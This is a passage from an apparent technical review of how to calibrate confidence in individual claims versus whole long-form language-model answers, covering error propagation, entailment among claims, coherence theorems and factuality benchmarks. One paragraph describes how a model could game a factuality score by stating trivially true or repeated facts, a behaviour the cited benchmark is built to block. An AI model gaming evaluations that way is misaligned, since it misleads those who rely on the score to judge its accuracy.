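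For the experiment they used the DNA task, in which the model replaces each letter with its complement. Each correct output letter depends only on the matching input letter, so altering earlier output doesn't change the right answer later on. The experiment had four steps:

1. Choose a position in a model's output and keep the original prompt.
2. Alter some of the letters before that position, either corrupting correct ones or repairing wrong ones.
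3. Have the model write the letter at that position again.
4. Compare the result with what the same model wrote at the same position after its unaltered output.

Corrupting the earlier output lowered the chance of a correct letter by 0.23 on average, and repairing it raised the chance by 0.12. Early mistakes therefore cause later ones, at least in this task. A change in the share of correct letters across the whole earlier output had about twice the effect of an equal change across the last ten letters, after adjusting each estimate for the other.

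The effect of the intervention looks smaller than the observed association. Over the intervention's full range, the chance of a correct letter fell by about 0.42 percentage points for each additional 1% of earlier letters that were wrong. At that rate, making 15% of the earlier letters wrong would lower the chance by about 6 percentage points. The comparison is inexact because the relationship isn't linear and the observed figure of 50% combines all the tasks. Still, much of the observed association probably reflects difficult prompts and weak models.

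Output length was separately associated with accuracy. With the correctness of earlier letters held fixed, the estimated chance of a correct letter fell by 0.43 as the output grew, with 95% of that fall in the first 67 letters. Amit and colleagues don't treat this as a causal effect because they did not vary length experimentally. They also note that they placed their alterations at random, while natural errors occur in particular places and forms.

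In prose, whether an early error leads to later ones seems to depend on which fact is wrong. Zhao and colleagues falsified details in the first sentence of GPT-4o's biographies, such as Harrison Ford's date of birth, and had the model continue. The accuracy of the following sentences barely changed, at 91.2% after a falsified opening and 90.8% after the original. A wrong date of birth has little bearing on what the model writes about a person's career. A wrong profession would have more, but changes like the one to Ford's date of birth don't test that.

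Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, selected 111 answers to obscure factual questions in which one of three models stated a wrong fact and then built on it. When they replaced the wrong fact with the correct one and let the model continue, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. But replacing it with a different wrong fact worked just as well. Among the answers where the model accepted both replacements, 55% had no later errors after the correct fact and 61% had none after the new wrong one, a difference that could easily be chance.

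When Sadi and colleagues asked the same questions separately, the models got only two of the 111 right. The first error therefore came from a lack of knowledge, not from suppressing a correct answer to stay consistent. Part of the improvement may also come from how the researchers selected the answers. They chose ones with errors built on other errors, so a new continuation would probably contain fewer such errors whatever fact it started from.

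In longer projects, a wrong premise can lead to more errors. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) traces links between errors made by AI agents that search for sources and write reports. For the Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the errors linked to later ones occurred in the first third of the work. These links come from matching later claims and actions to earlier false ones, not from an experiment, so they show only that the later errors may depend on the earlier ones.

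### Carrying doubt forward to later claims

Errors built on other errors are also harder to detect. Chakrabarti scored false claims by semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. For the four Qwen3 models above, the score was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that followed directly from a run of errors than on the first false claim in the response. Because the answers varied less on these later errors, a system that relies on that variation would give them too much confidence. The later errors were also almost four times as numerous as the first ones.

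Resampling whole responses can fail for a similar reason. In the example of the wrong profession, the new biographies repeated the mistake and resembled one another. When the model had to answer a separate question about the person's profession, its answers disagreed. Fan and colleagues built their method, interrogative uncertainty quantification (IUQ), around this difference:

1. The model writes five responses to the prompt and splits them into claims.
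2. It turns each claim into up to three short questions.
3. It answers each question several times without seeing the original response.
4. It estimates what percentage of those answers contradict the claim or the claims before it. The claim's faithfulness is 1 minus the average contradiction, so 1 means no contradiction at all.
5. The method adds up the unfaithfulness of the claim and of every earlier claim, giving less weight to those further back.

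If F(cⱼ) is the faithfulness of claim j, the total for claim i is

W(cᵢ) = Σ (1 − F(cⱼ)) × e^(−λ(i − j)), summed over j from 1 to i,

where λ sets how quickly the influence of earlier claims fades. Suppose it halves with each claim, and a response has four claims with faithfulness 1, 0.2, 1 and 1. Their totals are 0, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The third and fourth claims passed their own questions, but they still inherit some doubt from the second.

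IUQ then combines W with the share of sampled responses that support the claim. The published formula defines uncertainty as their product. This would give zero uncertainty to a claim that no sampled response supports, so the reported results probably come from a different way of combining them.

Fan and colleagues tested IUQ on six models, using 50 biographies and 50 other topics. The table shows average AUROCs. The last three rows cover four of the models and differ only in how IUQ treats earlier claims.

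| Method | Biographies | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| IUQ, six models | 0.864 | 0.740 |
| Best competing method, six models | 0.841 | 0.723 |
| IUQ, four models | 0.856 | 0.738 |
| Without influence from earlier claims | 0.849 | 0.733 |
| With influence that never fades | 0.812 | 0.727 |

Most of IUQ's advantage comes from asking separate questions. Passing doubt from earlier claims to later ones added less than 0.01, and passing it on at full strength regardless of distance did worse than not passing it on. That fits the evidence from GPT-4o's biographies, where an error had little influence beyond the next claim. In principle, a wrong premise should cast doubt on every claim that depends on it, however far away. But a rule based only on distance treats a wrong profession the same as a wrong birthday, even though later claims are more likely to depend on the profession.

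IUQ also uses about 47% more tokens than the graph-based method that was its closest competitor on biographies. Its scores rank claims and are not probabilities, because W can exceed 1 when several unfaithful claims occur close together. Anyone who wanted to multiply or average the scores into a confidence for the whole response would first have to calibrate them on separate data, and calibration would still not show how often the remaining errors occur together.

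## Claims that entail, repeat or contradict one another

Claims in a response can also depend on one another logically, regardless of which errors a model tends to make. If a biography says someone was born in Lyon, it also implies that they were born in France and in Europe. A splitter might list all three claims, and a model might rate them 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95.

All three claims are true whenever the first one is, so the all-true probability equals the confidence in that claim, 0.80. The product, 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.68, is too low because it counts the risk of a wrong birthplace three times. In general, if A entails B, then P(A and B) = P(A), so adding an entailed claim leaves the all-true probability unchanged.

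When two claims repeat each other, each entails the other. If a claim has a 0.90 probability of being true and a response states it ten times, the probability that all ten statements are true is still 0.90, but multiplying ten confidences of 0.90 gives 0.35.

Most responses mix linked and unlinked claims. If the same biography also gives a year of death with confidence 0.50, and that claim is independent of the birthplace, the probability that all four claims are true is 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40. Multiplying all four confidences gives 0.34. A system that multiplies confidences should therefore first drop every claim that the remaining ones entail. Comparing claims in pairs won't find all of these. For example, a birth in 1900 and a death in 1961 together entail a death at age 60 or 61, but neither entails it alone.

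### How splitting changes the score

The mean has the opposite problem. Suppose a response states that Ilse Varnholt directed the botanical garden in Aarhus (0.90) and that she died in 1961 (0.50). A splitter might turn the first fact into four overlapping claims: that she directed the botanical garden in Aarhus (0.90), directed a botanical garden (0.95), worked in Aarhus (0.95) and worked at a botanical garden (0.98).

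| | Two claims | Five overlapping claims |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Product | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The text is the same in both columns, but the mean rises by 0.16 and the product falls by 0.05. The minimum stays the same because a claim can't be less probable than one that entails it. The mean of 0.86 correctly estimates the fraction of the five claims that are true, but four of the five concern a single fact.

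The method used to split a response into claims can change its published score. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) applies several splitting methods to the same biographies and reports different FActScores for each. *Core* (2024) describes two ways a model could exploit this to raise its score without becoming more accurate. It could state vague facts that are trivially true, or repeat the facts most likely to be true. To prevent this, *Core* counts only claims that are unique and informative.

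Later work uses similar rules. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) fails a split if any claim repeats a fact. For example, a split fails if it turns a sentence about Microsoft and Google releasing chatbots into one claim about each company and a third about both. The instructions in *DailyReport* (2026), a benchmark for search agents, also treat a claim as a duplicate if another claim completely covers it. *TriQua* matched human annotation of 157 biographies written by ChatGPT better when it counted repeated facts once.

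*CaseFacts* (2026), a legal benchmark, gives some idea of how common overlap is. A language model wrote claims based on court cases and was told to avoid redundant ones. Among the 8,987 claims that passed a check against their source, a further check found 1,568 redundant pairs and 90 contradictory pairs within the same case. Resolving them removed 1,404 claims, or 16%. Overlap may be more or less common among claims that a splitter extracts from ordinary prose.

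Removing entailed claims also removes partial credit. If a biography says a person was born in Lyon when they were actually born in Paris, the entailed claim "born in France" is still true. Scoring both claims gives the response half credit for the birthplace, while scoring only "born in Lyon" gives it none. An evaluator who wants to reward the right country can keep both claims and weight them so that together they count as one fact. A system that deletes doubtful claims also has to account for entailment. It can delete "born in Lyon" and keep "born in France", but deleting only "born in France" achieves nothing, because "born in Lyon" still implies it.

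### Claims that cannot all be true

Suppose a long biography first says that Varnholt died in 1961 and later says that she died in 1963, and a model rates these claims 0.60 and 0.50. The probability that both are true is zero, so the response certainly contains an error. The product of the two confidences (0.30) and their minimum (0.50) are both far too high as estimates of that probability. The mean (0.55) is also too high as an estimate of the fraction of the claims that are true. At most one claim is true, so their probabilities can't sum to more than 1 and the expected fraction can't exceed 0.50.

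A response with 24 claims has 276 pairs to check for contradictions, and some contradictions appear only when three or more claims are considered together. For example, a response might say that someone was born in 1900, died in 1961 and died at the age of 55. Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three can't.

Models often give incompatible probabilities when they rate related statements separately. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) used 160 short texts, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. For each label, they asked whether it applied and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities of "yes" should add up to 1. For Qwen3.8-27B, the sum was off by 0.29 on average when confidence was measured by the probability of the model's first token, and by 0.12 when the model stated a number. With the first-token measure, the model rejected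 both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs.

Jev, a commercial model that its developer says was trained for calibrated decisions, missed by only 0.06. But it rated single labels too highly, and its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average. The questions were about a supplied text, so the rates may differ for claims a model makes from memory.

### Why a calibrated pool can be incoherent

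Confidences are coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. A claim then can't have higher confidence than another claim it entails, and the confidences of two contradictory claims can't sum to more than 1. Calibration doesn't require coherence, because its definition doesn't involve how claims relate to one another.

Suppose a model writes 100 biographies. It rates every city of birth 0.70 and every country of birth 0.50, so all 100 pairs are incoherent. The biographies also contain 200 claims about occupations and years of death.

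| Claims | Confidence | Number | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| City of birth | 0.70 | 100 | 60 |
| Occupation | 0.70 | 100 | 80 |
| Country of birth | 0.50 | 100 | 80 |
| Year of death | 0.50 | 100 | 20 |

The pool contains 200 claims rated 0.70, of which 140 are true, and 200 rated 0.50, of which 100 are true. It is perfectly calibrated because errors for one kind of claim cancel errors for another. Testing each kind as a separate group, as multicalibration does, would reveal these errors in this pool.

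Coherence doesn't secure calibration either. A model that rates both Lyon and France 0.99 is coherent, even if the person was born in Peru.

### Revising incoherent confidences

An evaluator can improve incoherent confidences without learning which claims are true. Suppose a model gives "born in Lyon" a confidence of 0.70 and "born in France" a confidence of 0.50. Moving both to 0.60 lowers their average Brier score whichever of the claims are true.

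| What is true | Brier score at 0.70 and 0.50 | Brier score at 0.60 and 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Born in Lyon | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Born elsewhere in France | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Born outside France | 0.37 | 0.36 |

In the first row, for example, both claims are true. The original score is (0.30² + 0.50²) / 2 = 0.17, and the revised score is 0.40² = 0.16.

To see why this works, we can plot the confidence in Lyon on one axis and the confidence in France on the other. The three possible outcomes are the points (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the coherent pairs of confidences fill the triangle between them. The point (0.70, 0.50) lies outside the triangle, and the nearest point in the triangle is (0.60, 0.60). Moving from outside a triangle to its nearest point shortens the distance to every corner. The squared distance to a corner is the total squared error if that outcome is true, so the move reduces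 the error whichever outcome is true.

The same argument covers any number of claims. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, trace the idea to the statistician Bruno de Finetti's 1974 work on squared error. They prove it for every continuous proper scoring rule, meaning a rule under which forecasters expect their best score when they report their real probabilities. Their theorem has two parts:

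- For every incoherent set of confidences, some coherent set scores better in every possible case.
- No coherent set has a rival that scores at least as well in every possible case.

Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, later replaced continuity with a weaker condition.

De Finetti also argued for coherence through betting. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane explain in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence* that both of his arguments lead to the same definition. A forecaster with the confidences above would pay 0.70 for a ticket worth 1 if the person was born in Lyon, and would sell for 0.50 a ticket worth 1 if the person was born in France. The forecaster loses 0.20 on these two trades and cannot recover it, because the Lyon ticket pays out only if the France ticket does too.

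The guaranteed gain can be small. A result in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) implies that the Brier score falls by at least the average squared change in the confidences, here 0.10² = 0.01. The guarantee also holds for a system that enforces only some of the logical links. This helps because checking a large set of claims for full coherence is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case, but small groups are easy to check.

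The theorem applies to the total score, so the score for a single claim can still get worse. If the person was born in Lyon, the confidence in Lyon falls from 0.70 to 0.60 when it should have risen. The guarantee also holds only if the links between claims are correct. If the biography meant the town of Lyon in Mississippi, the first claim is true and the second is false, and the revision raises the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.26.

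### Measured violations and saturated scores

In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) measured how often models break the entailment rule, using two-step questions from the MuSiQue dataset. A question might ask where the director of a certain film was born. The model answered the full question 16 times, then answered the second step alone 16 times, with the director's name supplied. Confidence was the share of answers that agreed with the most common one. They argue that confidence in the answer to the full question should never exceed confidence in the second step, because the full question requires both steps.

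Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking broke this rule on 31.0% of questions. Five other models, tested on smaller samples, broke it on 14% to 40%, with standard errors of 7 to 9 percentage points.

Scores that bunched near certainty appeared far more coherent, with violations on only 4.9% of questions. But a model that rates both the full question and the second step 1.0 satisfies the rule automatically, whether or not its answers are correct. These scores did worse on other tests. Different answers to the same question exclude one another, so their confidences should add up to 1, but the confidences the model stated in words missed that total by 5.1 on average. On short factual questions, stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.78, compared with 0.25 for agreement between samples (both measured with a squared version of ECE).

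Dragonevskiy found a similar effect after training models to avoid incoherent probabilities. A model with 7 billion parameters had almost no incoherence, but it was also almost maximally confident on most items. Evaluators who test coherence therefore need to test calibration too.

The 31.0% figure comes from two-step questions with short answers, not long responses, so it doesn't estimate how often the claims in a biography are incoherent. Sampling noise may also inflate it, because the test estimates confidence from only 16 samples. If a model's true confidence were 0.80 on both the full question and the second step, its estimated confidence would be higher on the full question about 41% of the time by chance alone. Matta and colleagues report that taking more samples did not reduce the inconsistencies, but their supporting figures are from a different test.

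Second, a coherent model can break the rule. Suppose a model assigns 0.95 to the claim that the director was born in Paris because it has misidentified the director. Given the right name, it may assign only 0.50 to that birthplace. The two confidences are about different people, so they don't conflict.

### Inferring probabilities from logical links

The revision from 0.70 and 0.50 to 0.60 and 0.60 changes the confidences as little as possible. Joint inference treats them as evidence instead. If the two ratings were independent, the four combinations of true and false would have these probabilities:

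- both claims true: 0.35
- only "born in France" true: 0.15
- neither true: 0.15
- only "born in Lyon" true: 0.35

The last combination is impossible. Removing it and rescaling the rest to sum to 1 gives 0.54 for Lyon and 0.77 for France. The low rating for France lowers the probability of Lyon, and the high rating for Lyon raises the probability of France. This can use the information better, but the theorem's guarantee no longer applies. If the person was born outside France, the Brier score rises from 0.37 to 0.44.

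Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation*, apply joint inference to one claim at a time. Their method, BTProp, has four steps:

1. A language model generates statements related to the claim. It splits the claim into parts, writes premises that support or contradict it, or writes corrected versions of it.
2. A second model labels the links as entailment, contradiction or equivalence. (The parts of a split claim need no label, because together they are equivalent to the whole.)
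3. The language model rates most of the statements by the probability it gives to "True". Corrected versions get a rating of 1.
4. An algorithm combines the ratings and the links into a probability for the original claim.

The last step accounts for unreliable ratings. On a set of labelled biographies, the model gave a rating of at least 0.90 to 65% of true statements but also to 32% of false ones. Such a rating is only about twice as likely for a true statement as for a false one. If a statement was equally likely to be true or false before it was rated, this rating raises the probability that it is true to 0.67, not 0.90.

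Suppose the model rates a claim 0.10. In the published tables, 12% of true statements and 30% of false ones received ratings that low, so the claim's initial probability of being true is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.30) = 0.29. Now suppose the claim entails a statement rated 0.95 and contradicts one rated 0.10. If the claim is true, the first statement must be true and the second false. If the claim is false, the method gives each statement an even chance of being true.

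Evidence if true: 0.12 × 0.65 × 0.30 = 0.023

Evidence if false: 0.30 × 0.485 × 0.21 = 0.031

The figures 0.485 and 0.21 are averages over the two even chances. The probability of the claim rises to 0.023 / (0.023 + 0.031), or 0.43. The related statements raise the estimate, but they don't override the model's first judgement.

Hou and colleagues compared BTProp with the model's own ratings and with SelfCheckGPT, which looks for contradictions between the original text and new samples. The table gives AUROCs for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

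| Dataset | Own rating | SelfCheckGPT | BTProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Science answers | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Mixed topics | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

BTProp scored highest on the two broader datasets, by 0.02 to 0.03, but resampling did better on biographies. On the science answers, most of the gain came from the corrected versions. Using only those versions scored 0.77, while only splitting claims into parts scored 0.68, well below the model's own rating. BTProp is also slow, because each claim needs its own tree of statements.

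*FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) retrieves outside passages for every claim in a response and builds a graph in which passages can entail or contradict claims and one another. Each claim starts with a 0.50 probability of being true and each passage with 0.99, since the source is presumably reliable.

In the paper's example, one passage entails a claim with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9. The weight for the claim is 0.8 × 0.108 = 0.086, and the weight against it is 0.206 × 0.9 = 0.185. The figures 0.108 and 0.206 include the small chance that a passage is wrong. The claim's probability is 0.086 / (0.086 + 0.185) = 0.32. If a third passage contradicts the second, the evidence against the claim weakens and its probability rises to 0.59.

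Marinescu and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to test three versions on 157 ChatGPT biographies with human labels. F1 combines precision and recall in finding the claims that Wikipedia supports.

| Method | F1 | Average error in fraction true |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore's prompt | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| FactReasoner, each claim with its own passages | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| FactReasoner, each claim with all passages | 0.83 | 0.11 |
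| The same, with links between passages | 0.83 | 0.11 |

The improvement came from comparing each claim with passages retrieved for other claims. Links between passages added nothing, mostly because the linked passages agreed with each other. The method also depends on recognising entailment correctly, and F1 fell to 0.53 when a smaller model identified the links. On responses without human labels, the results were comparable to those of existing methods.

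Neither method links the claims of a response directly to one another, so neither tests how much a correction like the one for Lyon and France would help with a real biography. The main results measure ranking or classification, not whether the inferred probabilities are calibrated.

### True claims that mislead together

A response can also mislead when each of its claims is true on its own. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, give the example of a biography by Llama-13b-chat which says that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The first date belongs to a swimmer and the second to an American football figure of the same name. Wikipedia supports every claim, so the biography has a FActScore of 100% even though it merges two people into one.

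No aggregation rule can detect that a response has merged two men into one, because a rule takes only the claims' confidences as input. If every confidence is 1, the mean, the product and the minimum are all 1. Two responses with the same list of claims get the same score, even if only one of them merges the men. The confidences don't include relations between claims, such as whether both dates belong to the same man.

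Chiang and Lee's measure, D-FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, matches each group to a single Wikipedia page, and checks the whole group against that page. Human annotators applied both measures to 100 biographies per model, all about people with ambiguous names.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 |
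| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9 | 83.2 |

Llama scored above Tulu on the first measure and below it on the second. Llama tended to copy sentences from the retrieved pages, which kept each claim accurate, but it was worse at separating people with the same name. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person. These are old models, and Chiang and Lee chose the names to cause confusion, so the gaps are weak evidence of how current models handle ordinary prompts.

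Matching people to pages doesn't help with other relations between facts. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence saying that Tokyo has a population of 14 million because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but the second doesn't explain the first.

The order of events can mislead too. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark built from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, the researchers shuffled them, and the model wrote them up as a continuous story in the new order. In one example, a man's violence comes before a breakup and the woman's outing with someone else. The shuffled version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

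Evaluators had to score the accurate summaries above the shuffled ones. FActScore reached an AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing, as expected for a method that checks each fact separately. The same model, GPT-4o-mini, reached 0.64 when it judged the whole text at once. The AUROC for these whole-text judgments fell from 0.69 when most pairs of events were out of order to 0.59 when only 5% to 15% were. Zheng and colleagues' method, DoveScore, checks the order of events as well as the events themselves, and it reached 0.65. Checking the order therefore made the deception detectable, but only weakly with the models they used.

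## When the two kinds of calibration disagree

Claim confidences can be calibrated when the response confidence isn't, and vice versa. Two small examples prove this for a response confidence that is the mean of the claim confidences and is compared with the fraction of claims that are true. Every response in the examples has ten claims, and no claim entails or contradicts another, so differences in length and logical relations between claims don't cause the disagreement.

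### Calibrated claims, miscalibrated responses

Suppose a model writes 100 biographies of well-known people and 100 of obscure people. It assigns 90% confidence to every claim about the well-known people. In each biography of an obscure person, it assigns 90% confidence to five claims and 50% to five others.

| Subject | Claims at 0.9 | Claims at 0.5 | Mean confidence | Fraction true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
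| Well-known | 1,000, all true | none | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Obscure | 500, of which 350 true | 500, of which 250 true | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Of the 1,500 claims rated 0.9, 1,350 (90%) are true, and of the 500 rated 0.5, half are true, so the claim ECE is zero. But the mean rating is 0.1 too low for every well-known person and, on average, 0.1 too high for the obscure ones, so the response ECE is 0.1.

Confidence still matches accuracy overall, since the average confidence across all 200 biographies is 0.8 and 80% of the claims are true. When responses have equal lengths, calibrated claims guarantee only this overall match.

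A rating of 0.9 means something different in each kind of biography. A claim rated 0.9 is always true when it appears with nine other claims at 0.9, but is true 70% of the time when it appears with five claims at 0.5. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) describes how errors can similarly cancel out across topics, so that a model that is perfectly calibrated overall can be overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about US state capitals.

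### Calibrated responses, miscalibrated claims

For the reverse case, suppose every response contains ten claims, and the model gives five of them a confidence of 1.0 and the other five 0.6. Four claims in each group of five are true.

In every response, the mean confidence is 0.8 and the fraction of true claims is 0.8. The response ECE and the response Brier score are therefore both zero, the best possible values. But 80% of the claims rated 1.0 are true, and so are 80% of the claims rated 0.6. Both ratings are off by 0.2, so the claim ECE is 0.2. The claim AUROC is 0.5, because the ratings are unrelated to which claims are true. If someone accepted every claim rated 1.0 without checking, one in five of the claims they accepted would be false.

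The mean depends only on the sum of the ratings, so raising one claim's confidence by 0.2 and lowering another's by 0.2 leaves it unchanged, regardless of how this affects claim-level calibration.

### A condition that closes the first gap

Claim calibration looks at one confidence at a time. A stronger condition asks each claim to be calibrated given all the confidences in its response:

P(yᵢ = 1 | p₁, …, pₙ) = pᵢ for every claim i and every list of confidences in use.

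If this holds, the mean is calibrated for the fraction true:

1. Take all the responses with one particular list of confidences. By the condition, the expected value of yᵢ among them is pᵢ.
2. Their expected fraction true is therefore (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n, which is their mean confidence.
3. Several different lists may have the same mean, say 0.7. Responses with each of those lists have an expected fraction true of 0.7, so all the responses with a mean of 0.7 do as well.

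The biographies of well-known and obscure people fail the condition, because a claim rated 0.9 is certain to be true when it appears in a list of ten claims with that rating. The condition also implies ordinary claim calibration, so it is stronger than response calibration requires. In the example with ratings of 1.0 and 0.6, the responses are calibrated even though they don't meet the condition.

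Nobody could test the full condition on real biographies, since a list of 24 confidences will hardly ever occur twice. For the mean to be calibrated, it is enough that each claim is calibrated given its own confidence and the mean confidence of its response. Among responses with a mean of 0.7, the share of true claims then equals the average claim confidence, which is 0.7 (counting each response equally). An evaluator can check this by sorting claims into a grid by claim confidence and response mean. This amounts to the multicalibration that Liu and Wu applied to groups of people, except that the response mean defines the groups.

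In the example, a correction based on that grid would raise claim confidences from 0.9 to 1.0 for well-known people and lower them from 0.9 to 0.7 for obscure ones. The mean confidences would become 1.0 and 0.6, which are both right. The claim Brier score would also improve, from 0.130 to 0.115, because the confidence in each claim would reflect the other claims in the same response. A system could instead leave the claim confidences unchanged and correct only the mean, replacing 0.9 with 1.0 and 0.7 with 0.6. That would fix the response confidence, but a reader who averaged the displayed claim confidences would get a different number from the one shown for the response.

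Forecasting has a precedent for judging confidences together. In *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Strähl and Ziegel (2015) define a forecaster's calibration relative to the other forecasters, prove that this is stricter than ordinary calibration, and apply it to the Bank of England's inflation forecasts.

Even the full condition doesn't guarantee that the product of the claims' confidences is a calibrated probability that all the claims are true, because it doesn't determine how often claims are true together. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) proves that the confidences for an AI agent's steps can be calibrated while their product isn't. It lists a multicalibration-style guarantee for the product as an open problem.

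### Paired measurements on long answers

Zhang, Yang and colleagues scored the same answers at both levels in *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, the most direct comparison of the two. They used three datasets: biographies of 500 people, LongFact's 1,140 questions on 38 topics, and WildHallu's 7,917 subjects taken from real conversations with chatbots. GPT-4o split each answer into claims and checked them against Wikipedia and Google results. The researchers reviewed 30 samples by hand and estimated a 6.4% error rate for the splitting and labelling.

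They tested seven models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families, and published claim and response results side by side for the smallest model in each family. The response confidence was the mean of the claim confidences, and the response label was the fraction of claims that were true. They did not recalibrate the scores, so the results describe raw confidence. The table gives the results for biographies written by Llama 3 8B.

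| How the system scored each claim | Claim ECE | Response ECE | Claim Brier | Response Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 20 new responses that support it | 0.100 | 0.056 | 0.178 | 0.033 |
| The same, ignoring responses that don't mention it | 0.374 | 0.358 | 0.373 | 0.181 |
| Probability of "True", claim alone | 0.326 | 0.272 | 0.339 | 0.137 |
| Probability of "True", with the topic | 0.355 | 0.340 | 0.358 | 0.173 |
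| Stated rating from 0 to 10 | 0.268 | 0.257 | 0.290 | 0.117 |

Five scoring methods, three models and three datasets make 45 such pairs. The Brier score was lower for responses than for claims in all 45, and the ECE was lower for responses in 41. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models that look well calibrated for responses are still poorly calibrated for claims.

### How much of the gap is arithmetic

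The Brier result would have come out much the same for almost any model. For one response with n claims, the response error is the average of the claim errors:

mean confidence − fraction true = [(p₁ − y₁) + … + (pₙ − yₙ)] / n.

Jensen's inequality implies that the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. Therefore

(mean confidence − fraction true)² ≤ [(p₁ − y₁)² + … + (pₙ − yₙ)²] / n.

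The left side is what this response adds to the response Brier score, and the right side is the Brier score of its claims. Averaging both sides over all responses shows that, with the mean as the aggregation rule, the response Brier score cannot exceed the claim Brier score, provided that each response counts equally in both. The difference is the variance of the claim errors within a response, averaged over responses. It is zero only if the claims within each response all have the same error.

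Zhang and colleagues pooled claims across responses, which gives long responses more weight, so the inequality doesn't strictly apply to their 45 pairs. But it does explain why all 45 went in the same direction.

Scoring whole responses instead of single claims can greatly lower the Brier score, even when the confidence scores don't separate true claims from false ones. Suppose every response has 20 independent claims, each with a 0.8 chance of being true, and a model rates all of them 0.8. The model is perfectly calibrated at both the claim and response levels. Its claim Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, but its response Brier score is a twentieth of that, 0.008, because true and false claims average out within each response.

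By that standard, Llama's response score of 0.033 on biographies isn't especially good. Its square root is 0.18, so the mean confidence typically differed from the fraction of true claims by 18 percentage points. If the claim errors in a 20-claim biography had been unrelated and averaged zero, a claim score of 0.178 would have produced a response score of about 0.009. The measured response score is almost four times as high, so many errors within a biography were in the same direction.

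It is fairer to compare each Brier score with the score of a constant forecast at the same level. About 47.5% of the claims in Llama's biographies were true, so rating every claim 0.475 would have scored 0.249, and resampling improved on that by 29%. For responses, the constant forecast's score is the variance in the fraction of true claims across biographies, which is far smaller than 0.249. Response confidence had a rank correlation of 0.80 with that fraction, which is separate evidence that it was informative.

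### Why ECE usually falls as well

No inequality guarantees that the ECE is lower for responses than for claims. In the example of well-known and obscure people, it rises from zero for claims to 0.1 for responses. The response ECE is higher in only four of the 45 pairs, by between 0.001 and 0.009. Three of those pairs involve Qwen2 7B. On LongFact, for example, its stated ratings had an ECE of 0.035 for claims and 0.044 for responses.

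Whether the ECE falls depends on the direction of the errors. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, averaging cancels none of the errors, and when responses have equal lengths, both ECEs equal the overall gap between confidence and accuracy. This is probably why the second method in the table has nearly the same ECE at both levels. That method ignores new responses that leave a claim out, so it gives a confidence of 1 to an invented detail that only one new response repeats and none contradicts.

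If some claims are overconfident and others underconfident, the errors can cancel in the mean. On Mistral 7B's biographies, the probability of "True" with the topic supplied had an ECE of 0.248 for claims and 0.083 for responses. The overall gap between average confidence and average accuracy can't exceed the response ECE, so unless length distorts the comparison, at least a third of the claim-level error must have run in the opposite direction from the rest. This is a real case of the cancellation in the example with ratings of 1.0 and 0.6, though only a partial one.

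Resampling can produce errors in both directions. Zhang and colleagues found that the confidence scores it produced were lowest in the middle of a response. They suggest that new responses repeat the general statements at the beginning and end, such as that a person is famous, but give different details in the middle. A true detail that appears in only three of 20 new biographies gets a confidence score of 0.15.

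Averaging can also hide disagreements between scoring methods. On WildHallu, different methods' scores for Llama's answers correlated more strongly at the response level than at the claim level. Two methods can therefore agree on which responses are reliable but disagree on which claims to doubt.

Resampling, the best method on biographies, has a claim ECE of about 0.1, which is evidence of miscalibration whatever the response-level figure is. But this error can be reduced. Combining resampling with the stated ratings, and adjusting their weights when the two disagreed, lowered Llama's claim ECE on biographies from 0.100 to 0.041. With stated ratings alone, the ECE fell from 0.268 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama to 0.106 for the 70-billion-parameter one, but with resampling it was 0.100 for both.

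Averaged claim scores were usually better calibrated than scores for the whole response. On Llama's biographies, the best whole-response method had an ECE of 0.368, against 0.056 for averaged resampling. Averaging lost this advantage when the claim scores were poor. On Qwen2 7B's biographies, averaging the stated claim ratings gave an ECE of 0.407, while a single rating of the whole response gave 0.243. Part of the difference may come from the question, since the model may have rated the chance that the whole biography is true.

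### When the final answer decides

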